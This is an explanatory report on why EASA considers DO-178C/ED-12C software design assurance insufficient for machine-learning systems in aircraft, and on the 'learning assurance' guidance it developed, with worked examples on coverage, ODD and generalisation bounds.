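# Why EASA holds that DO-178C/ED-12C design assurance is not enough for machine learning

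## How aircraft software is approved under the existing standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates civil aviation safety in the European Union. It issues type certificates, which new aircraft, engine and propeller designs normally need before entering service, only after the manufacturer has shown that the design, including its software, is safe. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have used a series of industry standards to show this for software. The current standard is DO-178C, whose European edition is ED-12C. Since 2020, EASA has argued that these standards cannot by themselves give confidence in behaviour that a program has learned from data. Its argument is based on how the standards provide confidence in ordinary, hand-written software.

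### From binding rule to industry standard

EU law contains very little about code. Part 21, an annex to Regulation (EU) No 748/2012, requires an applicant to show compliance with a "type-certification basis", the set of technical requirements that EASA fixes for the product. For large aeroplanes, most of those requirements come from CS-25. Its paragraph on equipment and systems, CS 25.1309, requires failures with worse effects to be less probable. If a design has novel features that the existing text does not properly cover, EASA can add an extra requirement called a special condition. Monzon Diaz's *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* describes special conditions from the point of view of an Airbus certification specialist.

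A programmer cannot work from a probability, so EASA also publishes acceptable means of compliance (AMCs), which are ways of meeting a rule that it has agreed to in advance. For airborne software, the document is EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which gives ED-12C/DO-178C its official standing. The standard is voluntary, but an applicant who proposes another method must show that it meets the same rules with an equivalent level of software safety, and must get EASA's approval for that particular product. An applicant who uses the standard must satisfy every objective that applies to the software's level. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a matching circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and EASA timed its own publication to coincide with it.

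Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the standard. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reports that the standard was first published in 1982, completely rewritten as DO-178B in 1992, and revised as DO-178C in 2011 by a committee instructed to keep it compatible with the 1992 text where possible. The core of the method is therefore more than thirty years old. AMC 20-115D also recognises companion documents on software tools, formal methods, object-oriented programming and model-based development, but none on machine learning.

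### Why software gets a level instead of a failure rate

Engineers can estimate a hydraulic pump's failure rate by running enough pumps for enough hours, because pumps wear out. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in a program is in every copy from the first day and does harm whenever the inputs trigger it. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) defines a failure as an occurrence after which something can no longer function as intended. It defines a development error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but does not count as one.

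Testing alone cannot show that the most critical functions are reliable enough. For flight control, the tolerable failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour, a figure that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on statistical certification of AI, uses as a model for other fields. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Showing with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a single failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

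When EASA proposed to amend its guidance on CS 25.1309, Airbus objected that an assurance level is not a safety objective. EASA accepted the comment only in part. It replied that, for development errors, a target such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example level A. The level sets how hard people must look for mistakes. The regulator accepts that effort in place of a measurement, and nobody calculates a probability such as 10⁻⁹ from the completed reviews and tests.

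Development assurance, also called design assurance, is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that a team has found and corrected its development errors. EUROCAE's *Development Assurance Principles for Aerospace Vehicles and Systems* (2022) lists two typical candidates for it: projects with significant interactions between functions, and products that nobody can fully analyse or test.

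### One function, from aircraft to code

Take an invented but ordinary function, a warning to the pilots that the aircraft is close to the ground with its landing gear up. Work on it starts well above the software, under ARP4754A/ED-79A, the guidelines for developing aircraft and systems. Engineers describe the function at the level of the whole aircraft, and safety assessors ask what happens if it goes wrong. The warning might stay silent when it should sound, or it might sound for no reason on a normal approach. How serious either would be depends on what else protects the flight, such as a gear light in the cockpit or a second warning system. Suppose the assessors class the worst case as "major". The function then gets development assurance level C, and in a simple architecture so does the software item that carries it out. (The item's own grade is its IDAL, for item development assurance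 level.)

Software's assurance level depends on how it is used, regardless of the technology. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel illustrate this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* with a camera system that recognises airport signs. If it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot, they put it at level D. A version that raises an alert and then brakes the aircraft could be level C, and one that steers an aircraft with no pilot would be level B or A.

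The table shows the full scale. The severities come from *DesCert* (2022), a study of assurance arguments for software, and the numbers of objectives come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision, decision and statement |
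| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision and statement |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of DO-178C, moving from level C to level B adds seven objectives. Six concern verifiability and compatibility with the target computer, and the seventh is decision coverage. The largest increase is between levels D and C. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of level E software.

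For the warning, system engineers divide the job between a radio altimeter, a gear sensor and the software, and give the software team its share of the system requirements. The team first writes a high-level requirement, which states what the program must do but not how. Here, the program must switch the warning on within one second when a valid height reading is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. The team then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. These require the program to read the altimeter ten times a second, average the last five valid readings, compare the average with 500 feet, check the gear signal and set the output.

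An engineer added the averaging so that one noisy reading would not set off the alarm. No higher requirement mentions it, so it is a "derived requirement". The engineer has to report it to the safety assessors so they can judge whether it matters that averaging delays the warning by a fraction of a second.

Documented links connect every step in both directions, from the aircraft function to the lines of code and the tests. This traceability lets a reviewer check that each requirement has code that implements it and a test that verifies it, and that each piece of code is there to meet a requirement.

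SAE International, the American body behind ARP4754A, and EUROCAE have since replaced these guidelines with ARP4754B/ED-79B. The European edition is dated 20 December 2023. In its 2024 memorandum, EASA named two gaps that applicants still using revision A should consider at levels A to C: how derived requirements are handled and how changes are managed. Clarifications followed in June 2026 in EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026). The SAE notice contains recommendations, not regulatory requirements. The older name is still used because the early debate on machine learning took place under revision A.

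### Testing, and checking that the code does nothing else

Testers write their cases from the requirements, not the code. For the warning, they would test heights just above and just below 500 feet, with the landing gear up and down, and use invalid altimeter readings to check robustness. When every requirement has its tests and the program passes them, the team knows that the program does what the requirements describe, but does not yet know what else it does.

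Structural coverage analysis checks for code that the requirements don't account for. The team reruns the requirements-based tests while a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Suppose the programmer reused a module from an earlier aircraft, and it still contains a branch that mutes the alarm above 160 knots. No requirement mentions muting, so no test was written for it, and the tool shows that the branch never ran. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) gives the usual explanations for such a gap: a requirement is missing, or the code has behaviour that nobody specified. The tests may also have been inadequate. An FAA research report on object-oriented software similarly explains that structural coverage measures how complete the requirements-based tests are and helps show that the program has no unintended function.

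Gaps in test coverage are routine. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a drone project measured against level B. In several files, the first tests covered fewer statements and branches than the developers had expected, and they had to plan and repeat tests to close the gaps.

The three coverage measures differ in how finely they look. The decision at the heart of the warning has three conditions, and four tests are enough to show the difference:

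| Test | Height reading valid | Below 500 feet | Gear not locked down | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Off |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Off |

Statement coverage requires each statement to run at least once. If the code starts with the warning off and switches it on only when all three conditions hold, test 1 is enough. Decision coverage requires the decision to be true at least once and false at least once, so it needs test 1 and any one of the others. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 2, 3 and 4 provide this because each differs from test 1 in a single condition, and in each the warning is off. With n independent conditions, MC/DC takes at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

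The measure suits code whose behaviour depends on its branches, as in most avionics software. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) notes that level A also requires independence for MC/DC, and level B requires it for decision coverage. In practice, this means that someone other than the developer does the checking.

### What level D leaves out

Much of the later argument about machine learning concerns level D, because it omits most of the checks on the software's internal design and code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) goes through the objectives one at a time. At level D, the standard does not require low-level requirements or structural coverage, and it sets no objective for the source code. At this level, AMC 20-115D also leaves the design description and source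 code out of the type design data, the records that define the approved product.

The team must still write high-level requirements, trace them to the system requirements, and show that they are accurate and consistent. It must test the finished program against each of them, including with abnormal inputs, and show that the program is compatible with the aircraft computer it will run on. Configuration control and quality assurance also apply. But the team can gather all of the technical evidence from outside the program, by comparing what it does with its requirements.

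### The argument that the standard leaves unstated

DO-178C is a set of objectives, with little explanation of why meeting them should make anyone confident in the software. Holloway and Graydon tried to write that argument down. At level D, it rests on the claims that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfactorily refines the high-level requirements. They put the low-level requirements, which appear at level C, in a separate argument about confidence, and several specialists in the standard agreed with that placement. They also put everything that level A adds to level B in the confidence argument. The main claim about the software stays much the same from level to level, but the more demanding levels add reasons to believe it.

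Their analysis also showed that the method depends on a separate safety process. All of these objectives concern correctness, and correctness ensures safety only if that process has supplied requirements that cover everything safety needs. A team that follows DO-178C will implement a bad requirement correctly. A crash caused by a dangerous requirement that was correctly implemented would not count as a software failure, which qualifies the common statement, repeated in *Bounding the Black Box*, that no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard.

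For most objectives, neither DO-178C nor its supporting material explains why a given set is enough. The DO-178C committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed much less on the reasons, and least of all on why an objective belongs to one level and not another. An applicant who proposes an alternative must still demonstrate equivalent safety, with little documentation of what each objective contributes.

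### What it means to train a model

In the process described so far, a person writes down a behaviour before the program has it. Monzon Diaz says machine learning inverts this sequence, because the expected behaviour becomes an input and an algorithm finds parameter values that come close to producing it. The usual case is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of numbers called weights. To train one to recognise airport signs, developers give it pictures labelled with the correct answers. An algorithm repeatedly measures the error in the network's outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The developers then test the network on pictures it did not train on. In the systems considered here, they next freeze the model, which means they fix the weights before installation so that they cannot change in flight. A frozen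 network gives the same output for the same input, like any other program. EASA's objection starts with the weights, because no engineer wrote them to satisfy a requirement and nobody can trace a particular weight back to one.

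## EASA's argument that the standards do not reach learned behaviour, 2020 to 2023

EASA set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018 and published the resulting plan, *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*, in February 2020 (EASA, 2020). By then, manufacturers had submitted their first applications for projects that made limited use of machine learning.

The roadmap divides AI into two families. "Model-driven" programs, such as expert systems, follow rules that people have written, and EASA treated them as traditional programming. "Data-driven" programs learn their behaviour from examples, and EASA wrote that these "cannot be assessed through traditional approaches", with no exception for small programs or functions of low criticality. The roadmap later gives the reasons in a list of eight challenges. Some are gaps that a committee could fill, such as the lack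 of agreed measures of accuracy. Others, which concern traceability, prediction, coverage and learning in service, affect how DO-178C produces confidence.

### The behaviour is in the data

In the landing-gear example, a written requirement sets the 500-foot limit, and a reviewer can find the line of code that contains it. EASA argued that the behaviour of a trained model is "by nature contained in the data set" and also depends on the learning process. Somebody still writes a requirement, for instance that the system must recognise airport signs in rain, but the network's behaviour in rain depends on which rainy pictures the developers collected, how they labelled them and how the training went. To connect the requirement to the behaviour, the developers have to show that the pictures are complete and correct.

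EASA wrote cautiously in 2020 that traceability "may become more challenging". It expected the difficulty to vary with the type of training. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, so the intended behaviour is at least defined. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward, and EASA thought the results might be less predictable.

Later papers were blunter. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives because nobody can match particular weights to particular functions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) also places the breakdown at the step from a requirement to explicit lines of code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) lists randomness among the causes. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs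 on the same pictures can produce networks that perform equally well with quite different weights. Because either set would do, no requirement explains why a particular weight has its value.

EASA's example of a hidden behaviour came from outside aviation. A network had learned to tell wolves from dogs fairly accurately, but it was identifying wolves by the snow in the background, a rule nobody had written. The engineer who averaged the altimeter readings had to report the addition as a derived requirement, but training can add a behaviour without anyone knowing there is something to report.

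### Deterministic but hard to predict

EASA accepted that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input. It was concerned about new inputs, for which the output depends on how the input relates to the training data and can be surprising and hard to explain. EASA remarked that people often mistake this for a lack of determinism.

The first roadmap added to the confusion by calling machine-learning applications "by nature probabilistic" and by giving predictability and determinism the same definition in its glossary. Under that definition, a frozen network counts as predictable. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) drops the remark about probability and defines the two terms separately. It defines predictability as the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state in numbers.

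Some engineers in the industry still reject the word "unpredictable". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they argue that the outputs are consistent with the statistics of the training data, and that similar inputs get consistent responses. Part of this dispute is about what is to be predicted. A developer can estimate how often a network will be right over thousands of pictures like those it trained on, but can't tell from the weights what it will do with a particular new picture.

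The other part is about facts. EASA's next reason was that small changes to an input, even ones a person cannot see, can alter the output. Bezzecchi and colleagues also write that models can be sensitive to variations, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about similar inputs.

This sensitivity makes it harder to infer from a few tests how a network will handle similar inputs. Someone testing the landing-gear warning has little need to try 312 feet, because the code shows that the program compares every height with the same limit. But a network that reads one picture correctly may still misread another that looks identical to a person.

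### A few pictures run all the code

EASA also listed the lack of a guarantee that a model has no "unintended function". It mentioned in passing that formal methods, which mathematically prove properties of a program, might "compensate for the lack of coverage analyses". The roadmap doesn't explain why coverage analyses would be lacking, but a small example shows why.

Take an invented network, far smaller than a practical one, that sorts grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into three kinds of airport sign. It has a layer of 64 units. Each unit multiplies all 1,024 pixel values by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Three output units combine the 64 results into three scores in a similar way, and the program reports the sign with the highest score. Training has to set 65,795 numbers:

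(1,024 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 3 + 3) = 65,795

The code itself might be twenty lines long, with loops that multiply and add, a check for negative totals and a comparison that finds the highest score. One picture will almost certainly execute every statement, since some of the 64 totals will be negative and others positive. A second picture, showing another kind of sign, covers any decision outcome that the first one missed. Each decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage, and the two pictures give enough coverage even for level A.

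Replacing all 65,795 numbers with random ones would leave the program unable to read signs, but a handful of pictures would still give full coverage because the code would be the same. Since coverage is the same for a trained network and a scrambled one, it can't show whether the trained one does something nobody wanted. The tests have tried two of the roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶ different pictures possible at this size.

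Coverage analysis exposed the forgotten muting branch in the landing-gear program because that behaviour had its own piece of code. If the network tends to misread signs when the sun is low, that fault has no separate branch, because the same multiplications and additions produce both right and wrong answers.

Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a single test case can also give 100% coverage of a real network, and Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier study in which one randomly chosen input did so. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a team can achieve the structural coverage objectives for a neural network, but that the result is generally not representative of what the network does. They found a different problem with the objective that tests must cover the low-level requirements. If the model itself serves as those requirements, nobody can show that the tests have covered them, because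 nobody can read them.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from the certification workgroup of the French-led research project DEEL, warns in general terms that existing standards may miss the intent of certification even where they apply. Coverage is a good example, because a report of 100% looks like evidence even when it misses that intent, whereas a team will at least notice an objective it cannot meet.

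### Models that keep learning

All of this assumes that developers freeze the model before installing it. EASA considered learning in service a much harder problem, because the software would keep changing after its approval. It called the practice incompatible with current certification processes and said allowing it would require large changes to regulations and guidance. In 2023 EASA kept the objection and asked for a "strong limitation" on such learning in safety-related systems.

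Few people in the field dispute this. Dmitriev and colleagues leave adaptive systems out of their analysis, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also plans to begin with models that stay fixed after deployment.

### Where DO-178C enters the argument

Neither roadmap names DO-178C or ED-12C. The first doesn't name ARP4754A/ED-79A either, and the second cites it only as the source of a glossary definition of "system". In both documents, EASA's argument concerns "development assurance" in general.

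EASA examined the standards in a joint project with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing autopilot software. The project, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the report on a follow-up project, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that the first study looked at whether ED-79A and ED-12C could apply to such systems.

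In Cima and colleagues' account, ED-79A covers the start and end of the work, when engineers manage the system's requirements and later verify that it meets them. The study added steps in between for preparing data, training a model and evaluating it, which gave the process a W shape. The usual software checks, such as those on execution time and memory, still apply to the program installed on the aircraft, but engineers also have to verify the model's accuracy after it is converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. They explain that "data and code drive the function instead of code only", whereas ED-12C was written for functions driven by code.

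The press release, reprinted in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), put the finding more strongly, stating that development assurance "does not provide means of compliance" for systems based on machine learning. In its own notice, EASA was more reserved, noting that the project had worked under certain assumptions and on one specific use case. Daedalean also had a commercial interest in the outcome because it wanted approval for its products, and the same press release announced that guaranteeing the safety of neural networks was feasible.

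A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE carried out a wider review. SAE issued it on 30 April 2021 as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and EUROCAE announced its edition, ER-022, five days later. The committee compared existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems, both airborne and ground-based, with a typical machine-learning project. Warwick's Aviation Week article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the committee's conclusion that the existing standards are not adequate and that the industry needs new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the conclusion slightly differently, saying that the traditional methods are not sufficient "on their own".

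This shows that the people who write the standards shared EASA's view, but it is weaker as independent confirmation. EASA belonged to the committee, and the purpose stated in EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) was to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used", which assumes that they cannot. Dmitriev and colleagues also noted that the review gave no detailed information on individual objectives. In 2022 they went through the objectives for level D only and found that a project could meet all of them.

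### Could weights count as a table of data?

Aircraft software has long used numbers derived from measurements. A program might look up a speed correction in a table that engineers fitted to flight-test results, and no requirement states each value. DO-178C classes such a table as a parameter data item, a category for data that influences what a program does without any change to the executable code, such as configuration tables and databases. Network weights also fit that description, so it is reasonable to ask why the standard can accept the table and not the network.

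Dmitriev and colleagues considered classing a network's weights as parameter data and rejected the idea. They report that section 6.6 of DO-178C requires the team to verify everything the program does as a result of the parameter file's contents. They judged this practical for small, simple parameter sets but impossible for large models that people cannot interpret. The file must be correct and complete even at level D, where the standard otherwise requires least, so a team would face this impossible task there too. They proposed treating the network as low-level requirements instead, because level D sets no objectives for those.

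Suppose the correction table covers 20 heights and 20 speeds, giving 400 entries. Each entry is the correction for one height and one speed, so an engineer can compare it with a measurement. The program interpolates between neighbouring entries, so a wrong value causes errors only at nearby heights and speeds. The team can therefore check everything the table does with 400 comparisons and a check of the interpolation. In the sign-reading network, a weight connects one pixel to one unit. The engineer has no measurement to compare it with, and changing it can affect the answer for almost any picture.

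The network is different, then, because it is large and its individual numbers have no meaning that a team can check. It matters much less that the numbers came from data, so EASA's 2020 sentence is too sweeping. EASA's 2023 chart of AI techniques gives regression analysis as an example of machine learning, and fitting a curve to test results is regression. A very small network with two inputs would be closer to the table than to the sign reader, because a team could calculate its output over a fine grid of heights and speeds and work out how far the output can stray between the grid points.

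EASA's argument is therefore strongest for networks that interpret camera images or speech. It is weaker for some other uses in the first roadmap, such as calibrating a sensor or estimating the fuel in a tank, which may have few inputs.

### What EASA did not reject

In 2020, EASA wrote that Part 21 and the certification specifications already formed an open framework for machine learning in aircraft design. It said that CS 25.1309, which requires more serious failures to be less probable, "could still be valid" if EASA and industry developed additional means of compliance and standards. The rule concerns failures and their effects, regardless of how the function was developed. EASA saw the gap one level below the rules, in means of compliance such as AMC 20-115D.

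EASA also expected engineers to keep using development assurance to define the intended function at a higher level and to specify the hardware and core software that run the model. In its view, the existing methods failed only for the layers of the design that depend on learning.

In its second roadmap, published in May 2023, EASA called this argument confirmed. It wrote that development assurance remained suited to capturing, validating and verifying the intended behaviour at the higher level, and to implementing a model in hardware and software. The heading of the first challenge changed from traditional frameworks "are not adapted to machine learning" in 2020 to "adapting assurance frameworks" in 2023. By then EASA had spent three years drafting guidance and had published a first special condition for machine learning, in April 2022. The roadmap still forecast the first approvals for 2025,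 so the confirmation was based on drafting and early projects rather than on approved systems in service.

EASA still held that existing methods did not cover the learned part, and described a "paradigm shift from programming to learning". It proposed managing the data as a "proxy for requirements traceability", to replace the missing links from requirements to code. A reviewer would check which conditions the requirements call for, whether the data set contains enough examples of each, and whether the labels are right.

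These questions are useful, but good answers to them don't show what the model has learned. In the wolf example, every label could have been correct. The reviewer also needs a full description of the conditions in which the system will operate, which EASA calls the operational design domain (ODD). EASA acknowledged that this is hard to capture when the input has many dimensions, as a camera image does. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes defining the ODD, and tracing it through to the neural network, as a key challenge.

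## Learning assurance and the parts of the old standards it keeps, 2020 to 2024

EASA proposes "learning assurance" to supply the missing evidence. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". This part of the definition follows the one for development assurance, but EASA adds that the product must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise to new data and be robust.

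The additions change what counts as an error. If the landing-gear warning fails a test, something has to be fixed, but a network that misreads 2% of airport signs may still meet its requirement. Learning assurance has to deal with a program that will sometimes be wrong even after everyone has done their job properly.

### From a research contract to a concept paper

The first CoDANN project drew up the process in 2020 but concentrated on data, training and generalisation. CoDANN II, which ran from July 2020 to May 2021, used a camera system that detects other aircraft as its example. Cima and colleagues used the project to examine what happens when a model moves from the computers that trained it to those on the aircraft. They also corrected a misleading passage in the first report to make clear that developers must not use the test data while training and choosing models.

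EASA wrote its own guidance in parallel, publishing Issue 01 of the Concept Paper in December 2021. It covered only "Level 1" systems, which assist a person. Issue 02 added "Level 2" systems, which may decide and act while a person oversees and can override them. It also added objectives for reusing existing models and initial objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data.

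Neither issue is binding. EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive, and the means of compliance as "anticipated". It also concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives.

### Around the W

Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's diagram is a W because the team trains a model and checks it, then converts the model for the aircraft and checks it again.

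Work on the camera that reads airport signs starts with the AI/ML constituent, a level EASA inserted between system and item. It contains the network and the ordinary code that prepares the images and processes the network's outputs. Engineers write the constituent's requirements much as before, then define its operational design domain (ODD) one parameter at a time. The parameters might include rain, distance and the height of the sun, as well as image properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. The range allowed for one parameter can depend on the value of another.

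The ODD partly makes up for the low-level requirements that a network lacks. It specifies the conditions in which the network must work, but not how the network gets from an image to an answer. EASA applies the old rule on derived requirements to the ODD. If the developers find that the network performs poorly in heavy rain and narrow the ODD to exclude those conditions, they have to tell the safety assessors, just as the engineer who averaged the altimeter readings had to.

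Data management replaces the links from requirements to code. The team sets requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and resolution, and must be able to trace every data set to its source through each intermediate version. It then divides the data into three sets. Developers fit the weights to the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set and keep the test set for the final check. This separation stops developers from fitting the network to its tests, as writing tests from the requirements does for ordinary code. EASA wants the test set of a safety-related application to share no data points with the other two sets, although a note elsewhere in the paper suggests that some overlap could be acceptable at low criticality.

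Nobody can usefully review 65,795 weights one by one, so for the training step EASA asks for evidence about the process that set them. The team documents the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the error measure it reduces and how it picks starting weights. The team must also show that training is reproducible and stable. One way is to retrain the model after replacing some of the examples, adding labelling errors or starting from other random weights, and see how much the model changes.

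Once the model is trained, testers measure its performance on the test set and check it against the requirements. They also need a substitute for the reasoning that made it unnecessary to test the landing-gear warning at 312 feet. EASA divides this substitute into stability and robustness tests. Stability tests use ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD. Robustness tests use harder cases, including fog, snow, inputs from outside the expected range and pictures deliberately altered to fool the network. EASA considers formal methods promising for this, but notes that so far they seem limited to "local evaluations", which can prove something about pictures that differ slightly from a given one, but not about all pictures.

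Most of the old safeguards still apply to implementation. Engineers freeze the model, remove whatever only the training needed, convert the file and turn it into a program or a circuit. If they also remove connections or otherwise change the model's behaviour, they must verify that change as part of the learning process. The result is mostly loops that multiply and add. Structural coverage is still a sensible way to check these loops for forgotten branches, but it cannot show that the network reads signs correctly.

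The team then has to show that its evidence about the trained model also holds for the inference model, the version that will fly. The team reruns the same test set, explains any differences, and repeats the stability and robustness tests. It then tests the constituent installed on the target computer and connected to its sensors.

The last step below system level is a check on all the earlier checks, which EASA calls "verification of verification". It comes closest to replacing structural coverage, because it is meant to support confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. The team confirms that the ODD was right, that the test set covers all of it, and that the tests cover every requirement. The team must also have measured performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters".

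Suppose the sign reader has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations to cover. All ten parameters together have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Testing in pairs is feasible, but it can miss a fault that appears only when the sun is low, the ground is wet and the lens is dirty.

ODD coverage is also a weaker safeguard than the structural coverage it replaces, because it extends only to conditions that somebody listed. Structural coverage found the muting branch in the landing-gear program although nobody had thought of muting. ODD coverage would expose the network that recognised wolves by the snow only if the developers had made the background a parameter. EASA acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough, and adds separate objectives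 on explaining how a model produces its results.

### Who covers what

EASA's diagram has a dotted line across it. Teams use traditional development assurance above the line and need processes adapted to learning below it. EASA warns against reading the line as the border between system and software. The old standards still apply below the line, where implementation relies heavily on them. The table shows how Issue 02 divides the work, using EASA's codes for development assurance (DA), data management (DM), learning management (LM) and implementation (IMP).

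| Work | Main guidance | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the constituent's requirements and verifying them in the complete system | ED-79B/ARP4754B | Old, with an expert review of the ODD added |
| Defining the ODD and the data requirements | DA-03, DA-04 | New |
| Collecting, labelling, dividing and checking data | DM-01 to DM-08 | New |
| Training the model and verifying it | LM-01 to LM-16 | New |
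| Developing the inference model as software | AMC 20-115D, through IMP-05 | Old, perhaps with additions on memory management |
| Developing it as hardware | AMC 20-152A, through IMP-05 | Old, except for graphics processors and similar chips |
| Running it on a multicore processor | AMC 20-193, through IMP-05 | Old |
| Showing that the inference model still behaves like the trained one | IMP-06 to IMP-10 | New |

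DO-178C therefore still applies, through AMC 20-115D, to the program that runs the network.

On the hardware side, the use of graphics processors remains unresolved. Developers generally train networks on these chips, which do many calculations in parallel, and often want to run them on the same kind of chip in flight. EASA says existing guidance covers programmable and custom chips, but not the "very complex interference mechanisms or non-deterministic pipelining" of graphics processors. When many calculations compete for the same memory, it is hard to prove how long the slowest will take, and a warning that comes too late may be useless. Cima and colleagues examined whether graphics processors could comply with AMC 20-152A and AMC 20-193, and described the difficulties in an appendix that stayed confidential until January 2024. In a paper that March, EASA still called for specific guidance.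 The difficulty has little to do with learning, since a hand-written program on the same chip would raise the same timing questions.

### Putting a number on generalisation

For machine learning, EASA partly departs from the practice of assigning software a level instead of a failure rate. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, it wants a conservative estimate, based on the model's measured performance, of how often each kind of failure will occur. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that linking probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more study.

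Objective LM-04 is central to this. It requires the applicant to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", which means a limit on the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory:

gap < √{[d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N}

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can sort into two classes in every possible way.

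For a model family with a dimension of one million, which is plausible for an image network, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.01, or one percentage point, at δ = 0.001 only with about 1.24 × 10¹¹ training examples. With that N, ln(2N/d) is 12.42, the numerator is about 1.24 × 10⁷, and dividing by N gives 0.0001, whose square root is 0.01. Labelling that many images at one per second would take nearly 4,000 years. Accepting less confidence would barely reduce N, because ln(1/δ) adds only about 7 to a numerator of more than 12 million. EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

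It suggests getting a bound from the test set in the meantime. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts the chance that the error rate on n test examples differs from the true rate by ε or more at no more than 2e^(−2nε²). For a gap of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence:

n = ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,005

That is about three million times fewer examples. The VC bound has to hold for every model in the family because training uses the data to pick one. The team uses the test set to evaluate a single model it has already chosen, so the model's flexibility no longer matters.

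Both calculations assume that the examples are independent random draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 38,005 frames from a hundred taxi runs may provide little more information than a hundred independent examples. The Hoeffding figure also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose or improve the model. EASA warns that if the team retrains the model after a poor result, the team may need a new test set, which could mean another 38,005 pictures.

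Even then, the result is far from the failure rates allowed in aviation. If the network reads all 38,005 pictures correctly, a tighter formula for the case of no errors can be used, and the true error rate is below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per picture, again with 99.9% confidence. The usual limit on a large aeroplane is around 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The units differ, but if the system read one sign per flight hour and every misreading counted as a failure, the team would need about 690,000 error-free pictures to show that it met the limit for major failures, and 6.9 billion for catastrophic ones.

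In EASA's worked approach, the engineers next calculate how much the ordinary code around the network reduces the failure rate by stopping some misreadings from causing failures. That code could, for instance, report a sign only when the network reads it the same way in several frames. This helps much less if the errors share a cause, because a low sun that spoils one frame will probably spoil the next. EASA also points out that these error rates are averages. A network with an average error of 1% could be wrong half the time at sunset, so its approach includes looking for parts of the ODD where errors cluster and limiting the system's use there if necessary.

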